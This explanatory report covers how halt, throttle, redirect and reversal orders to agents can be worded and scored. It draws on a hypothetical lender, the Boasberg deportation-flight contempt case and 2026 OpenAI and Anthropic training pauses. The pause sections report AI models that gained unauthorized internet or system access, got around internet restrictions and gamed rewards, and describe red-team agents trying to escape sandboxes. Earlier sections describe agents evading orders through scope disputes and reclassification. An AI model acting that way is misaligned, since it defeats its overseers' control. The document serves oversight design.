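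The same "Level off" advisory also sounds when an earlier "Climb" or "Descend" has created enough distance. In 63 of 138 such cases (46%), the pilot was still moving away too fast after eight seconds under Method A, compared with 5% when "Level off" was the first advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that these pilots were reluctant to give up the extra distance. Slow reactions probably also contributed, since the share was 21% among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds.

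Contractors are a closer match for the lender because they have money at stake, but the law uses more than the label to control them. It also requires written notice, sets deadlines and lets a court or board overrule either side's classification. A lender that classifies its own orders has no comparable body inside it.

If the lender's board labels its order a halt, agents that keep making 40 loans a day can no longer claim they took it for a throttle. An assessor should therefore expect some agents to evade the order by disputing its scope or timing instead, for example by claiming that it doesn't cover farm loans, and should check scope and timing first.

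## When does an order to change course also require undoing what was done?

People often dispute whether an order covers only what the organization does next or also what it has already done. A redirect leaves past actions in place, while a reversal undoes them. Suppose the lender's board writes, "We should have been lending to farms, not shops. Put that right." The agents could move all their capacity to farm loans and reasonably believe they had followed the order. But the 600 old loans would still be on the books, and a director might have wanted those gone too.

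### Signs that an order reaches backward

Four questions about an order's wording help to separate the two types. The quoted orders are invented.

| Question | Wording that suggests a redirect | Wording that suggests a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name past acts? | "Lend to farms from now on." | "Cancel the loans we made since May." |
| Does it set a date to return to? | "Switch by October 1." | "Put the loan book back where it was on May 1." |
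| Does it cover work in progress? | "Finish the applications you have." | "Withdraw every offer we haven't paid out." |
| Does it say who bears the cost? | "Spend what you need on retraining." | "We'll pay borrowers' fees for moving to another bank." |

Any of these signs can mislead on its own. The board may mention past acts only to explain an order, as in "The May loans were a mistake, so lend to farms." The agents need to check whether it also wants something done about those loans. The board may also refer to a past date when it only wants to throttle lending, as in "Return to last year's 50 loans a day."

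Withdrawing unpaid offers is consistent with both a strict halt and a reversal, so asking about them helps establish how far back the order reaches more than which type of order it is. Whether the order mentions cost is a useful sign, because undoing something usually costs somebody outside the organization, and a board that has considered this will often have decided who pays. But a board may simply forget to mention cost, so silence about it is only weak evidence of a redirect.

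If an order has none of the signs of a reversal, the agents should probably apply it only to future actions. If the agents have guessed wrong, the board can still order a reversal next week, whereas loans sold in a mistaken reversal may be impossible to buy back. This default works badly when an action is about to become permanent, because a week later it can no longer be undone.

### The deportation flights of March 15, 2025

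A U.S. court case that has lasted more than 18 months began with an action that was quickly becoming permanent. On March 14, 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and ordered their removal from the country. Five detainees sued early the next morning, all denying that they belonged to the gang. At 9:40 a.m. Judge James Boasberg, of the federal district court in Washington, barred the government from removing those five "from the United States" for 14 days. The government had already put some of the five on planes, and it took them off.

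Boasberg then held a hearing about everyone else covered by the president's proclamation. Katsas, Rao and Pillard (2025), in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump*, three appeals judges who disagreed about much of the case, give these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing begins |
| 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes carrying detainees leave Texas |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg gives an oral order |
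| About 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg issues a written order |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras, where they wait for several hours |
| Shortly after midnight | The planes land in El Salvador, whose security forces take most of the passengers to prison |

The oral order covered any plane about to take off or already in the air. Boasberg told the government's lawyer that "those people need to be returned to the United States" and left the method to the government, "whether turning around a plane or not embarking anyone on the plane". He promised a written version, "so you don't have to race to write it down". He later explained that by "not embarking" he had meant not letting anyone off.

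The written order, issued about 40 minutes later, barred the government "from removing members of such class" under the proclamation for 14 days or until further order. It did not explicitly require the government to turn a plane around or bring anyone back.

By the four questions above, the oral order was a reversal for anyone already in the air. It named the planes and the place to return people to, and it covered flights under way, but it left out the cost. The written order had none of those features unless the flights count as unfinished removals, which the parties have disputed ever since.

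### When is a removal finished?

The government considers a removal finished when a person leaves U.S. territory. Both planes had left before Boasberg gave either order, so on that view the orders applied only to later departures, which makes them a halt in this report's terms. The government obeyed that halt, since no more planes left to carry out removals under the proclamation.

In Boasberg's reading, a removal continues until the person passes into foreign custody. He wrote in April 2025 that his order had "only prevented class members' transfer from American into foreign custody", and that it had not required the government to turn planes around or bring people back to the United States. Read this way, the order was also a halt, but it covered removals already in progress. The government could have obeyed it by keeping the detainees under American guard in Honduras.

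The plaintiffs also say that a removal ends when custody is transferred, and they rely more heavily on the oral order. Danforth-Scott, Amdur and colleagues (2026), in *Respondents' Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, point out that the written order began "As discussed in today's hearing", which they take to mean that the two orders matched. The plaintiffs had asked for more that day. Their draft order, written before they knew that planes were about to leave, had one paragraph forbidding removals and another requiring the government to return anyone it had already removed.

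Judge Gregory Katsas treats that draft as evidence for the government, since Boasberg had it in front of him and issued only the equivalent of the first paragraph. Katsas also cites dictionaries and immigration statutes that connect removal with physical departure, and notes that the morning's order referred expressly to removal "from the United States". He thinks Boasberg had good reasons not to order people returned, because such an order would have faced serious legal objections. He concedes that the custody reading has "some force", but considers the order ambiguous, and courts resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused in criminal contempt cases.

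Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented and saw no ambiguity. At the hearing, Boasberg had worried that he would lose the power to help the detainees once another country held them, and she found it implausible that he had changed his mind within half an hour. The plaintiffs add that government lawyers understood him at the time. One of them, Erez Reuveni, emailed the agencies that evening, asking them to confirm that nobody covered by the order would leave the planes. Another, Drew Ensign, had told a different judge in an earlier case that people "aren't removed" until U.S. officials essentially release them. Katsas replies that the test is what the order objectively required, and that Reuveni had accurately passed on oral terms that the written order then omitted.

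The plaintiffs' draft is good evidence that "remove" and "return" were separate commands, and therefore that the written order didn't include a reversal. It is much weaker evidence about whether the order covered the handover in El Salvador. At 7:25 p.m. the handover was still hours away, so a judge could forbid it without ordering anyone to undo anything. Katsas answers that the ban on letting people off the planes was only a means of returning them, and lapsed along with the command to return them. That is a fair inference from the oral order's wording, but Boasberg rejects it.

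The word "make" could cause the same dispute at the lender. If the board writes "make no more small-business loans", an offer that the agents have approved but not paid out could count as a loan they have already made or as one they are still making. Agents that want to pay it out have a reason to prefer the first reading, because it would allow the payment.

### Cancelling an order

Later in the case, courts mostly cancelled one another's orders, which shows that a cancellation may change little. In April 2025 the Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's written order because the plaintiffs had brought the wrong kind of claim in the wrong district. Vacating the order didn't bring back the people in El Salvador, and Boasberg held that it didn't excuse anyone who had disobeyed the order while it was in force. On April 16 he found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt.

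On August 8, 2025, an appeals court panel vacated that finding 2–1. Katsas thought the original order was too unclear to support any conviction and would have ended the proceedings. Judge Neomi Rao objected more narrowly that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to enforce an order that no longer existed. Because the two judges agreed only on vacating the finding, the ruling did not require Boasberg to stop. The full court declined to rehear the case in November, and he resumed his inquiry. The government named Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, as the official who had decided to transfer the detainees. In December, Boasberg ordered Reuveni and Ensign to testify.

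On April 14, 2026, a second D.C. Circuit panel both vacated the December order and directed Boasberg to end the contempt proceedings (*In re Trump*; Rao, Walker and Childs, 2026). The judges again split two to one. Rao wrote for the majority that the written order "said nothing about transferring custody" and was therefore too unclear to punish anyone for doing so.

Judge Justin Walker agreed and added an argument, reproduced in *D.C. Circuit (2-1): Contempt Proceedings Regarding Tren de Aragua Deportations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Boasberg had told the lawyers that they needn't write down his oral order because a written one was coming. Walker took this to mean that the written order replaced the oral one, and the handover happened only after the replacement. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, arguing that the majority had decided there was no contempt before Boasberg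 could establish the facts, and that other litigants would now try to escape inquiries by offering their preferred interpretation of an order.

CBS News' *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying the ruling should end a "year-long campaign" against government lawyers. Lee Gelernt, who represents the plaintiffs, called it a "blow to the rule of law".

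The April order lasted about ten weeks. On June 22, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, *In re Trump*, and vacated that order. This might have left it unclear whether Boasberg could now hold his hearings, since the April order had also set a date for the pause on his inquiry to end. But the June order also states that the pause imposed on December 12, 2025, "is in effect". A board that cancels a policy would do well to specify, as the court did, which earlier arrangement applies in its place.

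The full court heard three hours of argument on September 29. Brett Shumate, for the government, argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job, according to AP (2026), which described the judges as often deeply skeptical of his case. He argued that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. Most of the judges seemed inclined to let the inquiry continue, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026). They gave no date for a ruling, and none had appeared in the news by early December 2026. Even a ruling for Boasberg might decide only whether he may continue the inquiry, not what "removing" meant.

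### The funding-freeze memo

On January 27, 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-13, which told agencies to pause grants, loans and other financial assistance while they checked them against the president's executive orders. The freeze was much wider than the one on foreign aid a week earlier. A federal judge briefly blocked it the next day, and the budget office rescinded the memo on January 29.

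Many recipients took the rescission to mean that funding would resume. But the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote that it was "simply a rescission of the OMB memo" and not of the freeze, and that the president's executive orders on funding remained in force. She said the aim was to end confusion created by the court's ruling. Two days later a judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, found evidence that the rescission was in name only, and temporarily barred the administration from freezing aid to the states that had sued.

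Leavitt's distinction is real, whatever one thinks of how the White House used it. People may have more than one authority for doing what an order tells them to do, and they have usually done some of it by the time somebody cancels the order. Rescinding M-25-13 removed the text but didn't necessarily end the conduct, because officials could still cite the executive orders. It also didn't compensate anybody who had missed a payroll because a grant was late.

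If the lender's board writes "The May lending policy is cancelled", its agents could still make small-business loans under their general authority to lend, and could keep the 600 old ones. To make the order a halt, the board would need to add that no other policy permits such loans. It would also need to say what should happen to the old loans, and depending on what it says, the order might be a reversal too.

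### Three ways to undo something

Once a board has clearly ordered a reversal, its agents must decide how to carry it out. They may be able to restore an earlier state, withdraw an unfinished action, or take a compensating action.

Restoring an earlier state is the most complete method, but it usually works only for things the organization controls entirely, such as its own records. Even then, it can erase too much. If the lender restored its ledger to the May 1 version, it would erase the records of the loans and of every repayment borrowers had made since.

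Withdrawing an action is often easy, but only for a short time. On the morning of March 15, the government withdrew the removals of some of the five plaintiffs by taking them off the planes. By midnight that was impossible for the later passengers. U.S. agents did fly a handful of women and one Nicaraguan man back, because El Salvador's prison wouldn't accept women or Central Americans. That physically restored an earlier state, but no one was carrying out a reversal.

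Compensating actions come from database design. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, in *Sagas* (1987), were trying to solve a problem with transactions that take hours. A database normally locks the records that a transaction is using until it finishes, so that it can erase a failed transaction without a trace. If the transaction is long, everyone else has to wait. They proposed breaking it into a series of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect at once and has a matching compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. If the series has to be abandoned after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

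T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose the lender approves a loan (T1), pays it out (T2) and then pledges it to another bank as security for its own borrowing (T3). The lender has to release the pledge (C3) before it can sell the loan (C2), and it has to sell the loan before it can close the file (C1).

Compensation doesn't return everything to where it was. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, six more passengers book, and the first of the six then cancels. The right total is 85. Resetting the count to 80, where it stood before that passenger booked, would also erase the other five bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that even a posted letter or a printed check could be compensated for, by sending a second letter of explanation or asking the bank to stop payment. But a second letter can't make the recipient forget the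 first, and their method doesn't try to correct what other people did after seeing a result that was later cancelled.

The saga model fits the lender imperfectly. A saga compensates for an unfinished series of steps, using actions that a programmer prepared in advance. A board's reversal usually comes after the series has finished, and perhaps nobody planned for it. The lender can still follow the practice of writing down what would offset a new kind of action before adopting it. If nothing would, the board may want to require its own approval for that action.

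### When a reversal needs somebody else's help

In his contempt finding, Boasberg offered to drop the matter if the government asserted custody over the men in El Salvador so that they could challenge their removal in court. This would have made up for the hearing they had missed, though it wouldn't have undone their removal from Texas on March 15.

The offer depended on El Salvador's cooperation and became harder to accept over time. In July 2025 El Salvador released the men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. Katsas doubted that the United States could still get custody of them, and pointed out that they might prefer freedom in Venezuela to detention in America while their cases continued. People harmed by an action don't always want it undone, especially after they have begun to adapt to it. Most borrowers would likewise be dismayed if the lender reversed their loans.

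Courts have dealt with this dependence on others by choosing verbs carefully. In the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, the Supreme Court agreed that a judge could order officials to "facilitate" his release but questioned whether she could order them to "effectuate" it. Officials can facilitate a release by working toward it, but to effectuate it they must achieve it, which here depended partly on El Salvador.

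Judge William Martinez of Denver used the same verb when he ordered officials to immediately "facilitate" the return of a Guinean woman whom the government had deported to Ghana (Talking Points Memo, *Judge Urges Congress to Intervene After Brutal ICE Arrest and Deportation*). The order cannot be mistaken for a ban on future deportations, because it specifies a past act and the state to restore. It does not specify how hard officials must try, and Ghana had meanwhile tried to send her on to other countries.

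A board that orders its lender to sell old loans must also choose whether to require an effort or a result, since a sale needs a buyer. If it requires only an effort, the agents can advertise the loans at a price no bank would pay and report that they tried. If it requires a result, they may have to accept a very low price. Setting a minimum price and a deadline would avoid both problems.

### Undoing 600 loans

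Suppose 150 of the 600 loans under the old policy are offers that borrowers have accepted but the lender hasn't paid out. The lender can withdraw those offers if its contracts allow it. The other 450 borrowers have the money and have presumably spent it, so the lender can only compensate for those loans. The board orders a full reversal. The agents withdraw all 150 offers and sell 360 of the paid loans to other banks, but they can't find a buyer for the remaining 90.

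| Meaning of "full reversal" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The lender withdraws everything it can withdraw | 150 ÷ 150 | 100% |
| The lender no longer holds any of the loans | (150 + 360) ÷ 600 | 85% |
| No borrower owes money because of the policy | 150 ÷ 600 | 25% |
| Everyone affected is as well off as before | Needs information about each borrower | Unknown |

The agents also sold 360 loans, which shows that they could have undone more. This weakens one possible defense of the top row, that they had undone everything they could.

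The second meaning is the sensible one if the board wanted to get rid of risk. The third would suit a board that thought the loans were harming borrowers, since selling the loans wouldn't help them. But it would require the lender to forgive 450 debts, and a board would hardly want its agents to infer that from the word "reverse".

Under the last meaning, a withdrawal can fall short even if it succeeds under the other three. A bakery that ordered an oven after accepting a loan offer is worse off if the lender withdraws the offer, so the lender might owe it something even though no money was lent. In principle, compensation could extend further, because the oven's maker may have hired somebody to fill the order. A board has to limit who is compensated, most naturally to the people the lender dealt with directly.

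The cost of a reversal is another reason not to read one into a vague order. If the 450 paid-out loans average $40,000 each, they are worth $18 million, and selling them all at 95 cents on the dollar would lose the lender $900,000. The agents would cause that loss if they guessed that "put that right" meant selling the loans, when the board only wanted more farm loans.

Delay reduces how much can be undone. If the lender pays out 30 of the 150 offers each day, only 60 remain to withdraw after three days. Agents that then withdraw all 60 would score 100% if the assessor counts only the offers still available that day, but 40% if the assessor counts the 150 available when the order arrived. The assessor should use the 150, since otherwise an organization could make its own reversal easier by hurrying to finish whatever the board wanted undone.

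Actions rushed through before an order arrives are harder to deal with. Pillard wrote that the government "rushed to dispatch" the two planes while the hearing was under way. Katsas found the speed unsurprising, because the government regarded the detainees as dangerous to hold for long. The lender's agents might likewise pay out 100 offers in the hour before a board meeting, either because they expect a reversal or because it is the last day of the month. Payment records from earlier months would help an assessor tell which reason applied.

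The board could settle most of this in a few lines: "Withdraw all unpaid offers today, and pay borrowers up to $2,000 for costs they can document. Sell the paid loans by December 31 for at least 95 cents on the dollar. Keep any you can't sell at that price, and tell us how many." Keeping the 90 unsold loans would then comply with the order, provided the agents had really offered them at 95 cents.

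## How should one order that halts, slows and reverses different activities be read?

A board that wants old loans undone usually has plans for new loans too, and it may put them all in one order. A composite order like this applies different types of order to different activities. Suppose the lender makes 50 loans a day to shops and 20 to restaurants, and on March 20 its board writes, "Stop new loans to shops, halve loans to restaurants, withdraw offers made since March 1."

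No single type fits the whole order, so the agents should split it into clauses, each with one activity, one type and one measure.

| Clause | Activity | Type | Measure of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | New loans to shops | Halt | Fall in the daily rate ÷ old daily rate |
| Restaurants | New loans to restaurants | Throttle | Fall in the daily rate ÷ required fall, capped at 100% |
| Offers | Unpaid offers made since March 1 | Reversal | Offers withdrawn ÷ offers open when the order arrived |

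A clause that needs two measures probably contains two orders. For example, "Get out of shop lending" might require one count of new loans and another of old loans sold.

Splitting the order also makes the agents read its wording more closely. "Halve loans to restaurants" could mean making half as many new loans, making each new loan half as large, or cutting existing loans by half, which would be a reversal. The board wrote "new" for shops but not for restaurants. It may have wanted existing restaurant loans reduced too, but more likely it just didn't repeat the word. The agents should tell the board which meaning they assumed.

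"Since March 1" has a start date but no end date. An offer that the lender makes to a restaurant tomorrow will also have been made since March 1. Read literally, the order would require the agents to withdraw that offer too, and restaurants would get no loans. The agents should read the period as ending when the order arrived, because otherwise the board would have had no reason to ask for half.

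### Activities under two clauses, or none

A bakery with tables is both a shop and a restaurant. Suppose 8 of the 50 daily shop loans go to such bakeries. If the agents reclassify them as restaurants, the baseline for restaurants rises from 20 loans a day to 28. The lender could then make 14 loans a day, half the new baseline, instead of the 10 the board expected, and still score 100% on both clauses. To prevent this, the agents should keep the categories the lender used before the order and report the doubtful cases.

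Neither clause covers hairdressers, so the lender can keep lending to them. The order also doesn't stop it from using its idle shop-lending agents to lend hairdressers more.

OpenAI measured a similar shift in its own research. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on Astra, a model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, to its more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing capacity for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2% in the following week, while capacity for other models rose 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total capacity in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by only about 2%.

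OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, and it had heard anecdotes of them doing so. That didn't violate the restriction, which covered only Astra. The shift did no harm if the restriction was meant to contain Astra, but a restriction meant to slow research as a whole would have failed almost completely, even if everyone obeyed its only clause. The lender's board can guard against this by adding a clause for everything else, such as "Keep all other lending at its present rate."

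### Exceptions that swallow the rule

Suppose the board adds "except existing customers" to the clause about shops, and 40 of the 50 daily shop loans go to existing customers. The halt now covers only 10 loans a day, so full compliance cuts shop lending by 20%. The clause is a halt on shop loans to new customers but a throttle on shop lending as a whole.

Agents could also enlarge the exception. If a shop becomes a customer by opening a free account, the agents could open accounts for the other ten applicants each morning and lend to them in the afternoon. The board can prevent this by limiting the exception to shops that were customers on March 20. Before approving any exception, the board should also ask how much of the activity it covers. In the foreign-aid dispute, the agencies defended nearly all of their suspensions under an exception for the terms of individual awards.

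An assessor should therefore report completeness both for the loans the clause covers and for all shop lending. Here the scores would be 100% and 20%.

### Clauses that depend on each other

The lender's agents probably use the same software to make offers and to withdraw them. If the lender carries out the halt by cutting off the agents' access to that software, they can no longer withdraw anything. The lender would then pass a stand-down drill, in which agents must lose access to every system, without having carried out the reversal.

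The order in which the agents carry out the clauses can prevent this. The following sequence is a suggestion, not an established procedure:

1. Stop paying out offers made since March 1, while the lender can still withdraw them.
2. Stop approving shop loans, but keep the agents' access to the offer system.
3. Withdraw the offers and confirm that borrowers have received the notices.
4. Bring restaurant lending down to 10 loans a day.
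5. Remove any access that the agents no longer need.

The first two steps should take minutes if the software allows it, while withdrawing the offers may take days. The agents can start one step before finishing the previous one, as long as they keep the offer system running until the third is complete.

Clauses can also conflict. A restaurant offer made on March 10 falls under two clauses, but the agents can follow both by withdrawing it and still making 10 other restaurant loans a day. The clauses would conflict if restaurant loans took two weeks to go from offer to payment. Withdrawing every recent offer would then leave the lender with no restaurant loans to pay out for about two weeks. The throttle requires it to keep lending, so carrying out the reversal in full would violate the throttle.

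Simple rules of precedence don't settle this well. "The strictest clause wins" fails because the four types can't be ranked from mild to strict. Lawyers often let a specific provision override a general one, but these clauses are specific in different ways, one about the borrower and the other about the date. Letting the last clause win would give weight to a sequence that the board may not have thought about.

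A more workable rule is that the agents should take a course of action that satisfies both clauses, if there is one. If there isn't, they should follow any priority the board has stated. Without a stated priority, they should take the step the board can most easily change afterward and ask for clarification. For the restaurant offers, that means neither paying out nor withdrawing them until the board replies. Restaurant lending stops in the meantime, but the board can restart it the next day, whereas a borrower who has received a withdrawal notice may have gone elsewhere.

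Waiting can do harm, though. If a contract requires the lender to pay by Friday, holding the offer over the weekend has much the same effect as withdrawing it, and may add a penalty. The agents then need to tell the board the deadline when they ask their question.

### Combining the clause scores

Suppose that a week later the lender has cut shop loans from 50 a day to 5, cut restaurant loans from 20 to 10, and withdrawn 60 of the 300 offers that were open when the order arrived. The halt is 90% complete, the throttle 100% and the reversal 20%. An assessor could combine these figures in several ways.

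| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (90 + 100 + 20) ÷ 3 | 70% |
| Mean, if a halt must be total to count | (0 + 100 + 20) ÷ 3 | 40% |
| Minimum | Lowest of 90, 100 and 20 | 20% |
| Product | 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 | 18% |

The mean hides the failed reversal, because high scores on shops and restaurants offset the 240 offers that the lender never withdrew. It also depends on how finely the assessor splits the order. If the lender persuades the assessor to count restaurant lending in four districts as four clauses, all fully complete, the mean rises to (90 + 400 + 20) ÷ 6, or 85%, even though the lender's conduct hasn't changed. The mean is more useful when the clauses are about equally important and success on one can make up for failure on another.

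The minimum is useful for detecting failures because the lender can't hide one behind better results elsewhere. But it misleads when the worst clause is trivial. If only five offers had been open and the lender had withdrawn one, it would still score 20%, the same as a lender that completed just 20% of every clause. The minimum therefore gives the agents no credit for improving anything except their worst result.

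The product of the completion rates suits clauses that are all necessary for one purpose, such as stopping a fraud that can continue through any clause left undone. But longer orders get lower scores for the same level of completion on each clause. A lender that completes 90% of each of ten clauses scores only 35%.

Weighting by harm is better in principle. Suppose the board estimates that ignoring the clause on shops would cost $300,000, ignoring the one on restaurants $100,000, and ignoring the one on offers $600,000. The weighted score is (0.9 × 300 + 1 × 100 + 0.2 × 600) ÷ 1,000, or 49%. With estimates of $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000, the same conduct would score 86%. Because the weights matter so much, the board, not the lender, should set them, and it should do so before it sees the results.

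The calculation also assumes that harm falls in proportion to how much of the order is carried out, which may be wrong. If the board was worried about fraud, the five shop loans still going out each day might be the fraudulent ones. An assessor who knows which parts of the order remain undone can estimate the harm from those loans and offers.

The assessor should report the three scores separately, along with the order in which the agents acted, because a single number cannot show why a clause failed. For example, if the agents cut shop lending quickly by switching off the offer system, the action that earned 90% on the halt may also have caused the 20% on the reversal. If the board needs one figure as well, the minimum is safer when every clause is essential, and a harm-weighted mean is better when the clauses address separate problems.

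### How OpenAI and Anthropic worded their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published composite texts in 2026 about pausing some of their work. These texts are real examples of clauses with different scopes and conditions. But they record companies' decisions about their own work, not orders to AI agents, so they can't show how agents would respond to such orders.

The pauses came after AI models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or the live internet during testing or training. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. The main clauses come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's September statement as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, and Anthropic's *Improving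 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and month | What it halted | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Some other research, under stronger controls | Two-week pause while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | More evidence that models behave as intended, and tests of its safeguards |
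| OpenAI, September | Training of the model that got around its internet restrictions | Nothing on this model's training | None, because OpenAI won't resume it |
| OpenAI, September | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models | By implication, work on less capable models | Confirmation that it had closed the gap, and more security testing |
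| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | By implication, evaluations of released models | New security practices for outside testers |
| Anthropic, August | Internal cybersecurity evaluations, briefly | By implication, other internal evaluations | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | By implication, lower-risk RL | A new monitoring tool, with manual review or an updated tool for some environments |

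The months are those of the announcements, and some of the pauses had begun earlier.

OpenAI said its August measures, including the two-week pause, "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Here too, halting one part of an activity throttled the activity as a whole.

The condition for the largest run changed slightly between announcements. In August, OpenAI wanted more evidence about how its models behaved before proceeding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. New requirements aren't evidence of good behavior, although OpenAI may have had both. OpenAI also called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so outsiders can't tell whether the halt interrupted a run in progress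 or only delayed its start.

### The September wording

The phrase "with tool-use" in OpenAI's September pause could apply only to inference (running a model to get an output). On that reading, which Business Standard adopted, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, with or without tools. If the phrase also applies to training and evaluation, training without tools could continue. By adding "(defined broadly)", OpenAI signaled that doubtful cases should count as tool use, but an outside assessor would still need the definition.

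One of OpenAI's conditions for resuming, more red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), also seems to have required some of the paused work. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models for this. This looks like inference with tools, so OpenAI presumably made an exception or interpreted its pause more narrowly than the wording suggests. The lender has the same problem when it switches off the system it needs to withdraw offers, and its board could avoid it by writing "except for tests needed to meet these conditions".

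The incident also showed that a standing rule that relies on an automatic stop needs a named person to take over when that stop fails. In August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run. On September 20, the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

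OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, by its count 11 days after the pause began. The sentence that The Tribune quotes doesn't mention evaluation, which the pause had covered, so it's hard to match the announcements clause by clause. The resumed work also differed from the paused work because OpenAI had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. A board that lets its lender resume after a halt should therefore state any new terms as well as the rate of lending.

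### Anthropic's staged resumption

Anthropic restarted its paused work in stages, which let safer work resume without waiting for the hardest cases. By August 31, its internal and external cybersecurity evaluations were running again, while some RL environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitoring tool. But Anthropic had said it paused only "higher-risk" RL environments, and then wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which could mean most of the paused environments or most of all RL. If it meant all RL, that majority would include work that had never stopped, and an assessor would overestimate how much of the halt had ended.

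Under one of its new practices, Anthropic asks outside testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, models were told they had no access when they did. If a claim like that is false, it gives the agent no instruction to follow.

The same text describes earlier measures of other types. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model that had learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version. This was a reversal, after which the same work continued in a changed form. In the spring, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This redirect was temporary but had no set end date, because each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

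Two clauses that seem to conflict can work together. In an April freeze, Anthropic halted all changes to the RL environments it used in production for about a month, but asked the people who had built them to test and fix them during that time. The two instructions were compatible because every fixed environment had to pass a new review before entering another training run. Similarly, during a halt, the lender could let agents correct old application files but forbid them to use the corrected files for new loans.

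Such a condition is only as reliable as the people who apply it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The companies also decided for themselves when they had met their conditions for resuming. A lender's board should keep that decision or give it to someone who gains nothing when lending restarts.

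## What should a machine-readable order contain?

Outsiders had trouble matching OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements to each other because both companies described their pauses in ordinary prose. A principal can avoid some of this trouble by putting each detail of an order in its own labeled field. Software can then check for missing details before sending the order, and the agents don't have to work out which words describe the activity and which describe the limit.

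### Fields and the confusions they prevent

The fields below are a proposal, not a standard. Each prevents a mistake that a vaguer order would allow.

| Field | What the principal enters | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Halt, throttle, redirect or reversal | Scoring a halt as if it were a throttle |
| Activity and scope | What the order covers, in categories that existed before the order | Booking shop loans as restaurant loans |
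| Target | A rate, a new aim or a past state | Treating a cut of one loan a day as compliance |
| Baseline | The earlier rate, or the date to return to | Measuring a cut from an unusually busy month |
| Work in progress | Finish it, freeze it or withdraw it | Paying out approved loans during a halt |
| Start | When conduct must change | Waiting for a convenient moment |
| Duration and expiry | An end date, or "until released" | Restarting because the danger seems to have passed |
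| Supersedes | Earlier orders and goals that no longer apply | Pursuing an old growth target |
| Issuer | Who made the decision and who sent it | Obeying a messenger who exceeded its authority |
| Purpose | One sentence on what the order is for | Meeting the target in a way that defeats the order |
| Acknowledgement | What the agents must report back, and by when | Mistaking delivery for understanding |

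The type determines which other fields the principal has to fill in. A halt needs no target, but it needs an entry for work in progress. A throttle needs a minimum, a maximum and a period over which to count. A redirect needs the new aim and the share of resources that must serve it. A reversal needs a list of past actions or a date to go back to, and a statement of how far to go if the agents can't undo everything. A form that enforces these rules can reject a throttle without a rate, so a board could no longer write only "throttle small-business lending" and leave its agents to choose the number.

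An order's expiry can mean either the date when the order stops applying or the date after which nobody should act on a message that arrives late. If a halt sits in a queue for three days, the agents should still carry it out. If an order to resume lending is delayed that long, the board may have changed its mind, and acting on the order could restart lending the board has just stopped again. Orders to resume therefore need a last date for acting on them, while a halt usually shouldn't have one.

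The issuer field has separate entries for the decision-maker and the sender, so the agents can tell whether the company secretary is relaying the board's order or giving one of her own.

### The lender's order as a message

Suppose the lender's board decides that by "pull back on small-business lending" it meant a throttle for the winter. It could send this:

```
order:         2026-41, definitions version 3
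type:          throttle
activity:      new small-business loans, including farms
               that met the size test on October 1
target:        45 to 50 loans paid out each business day
baseline:      100 loans each business day (October average)
in progress:   pay out approved loans, counting them
               toward the target
past loans:    no change
start:         December 1, 9:00 a.m.
end:           March 1, then 100 loans each business day
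supersedes:    2026 growth target for small-business loans
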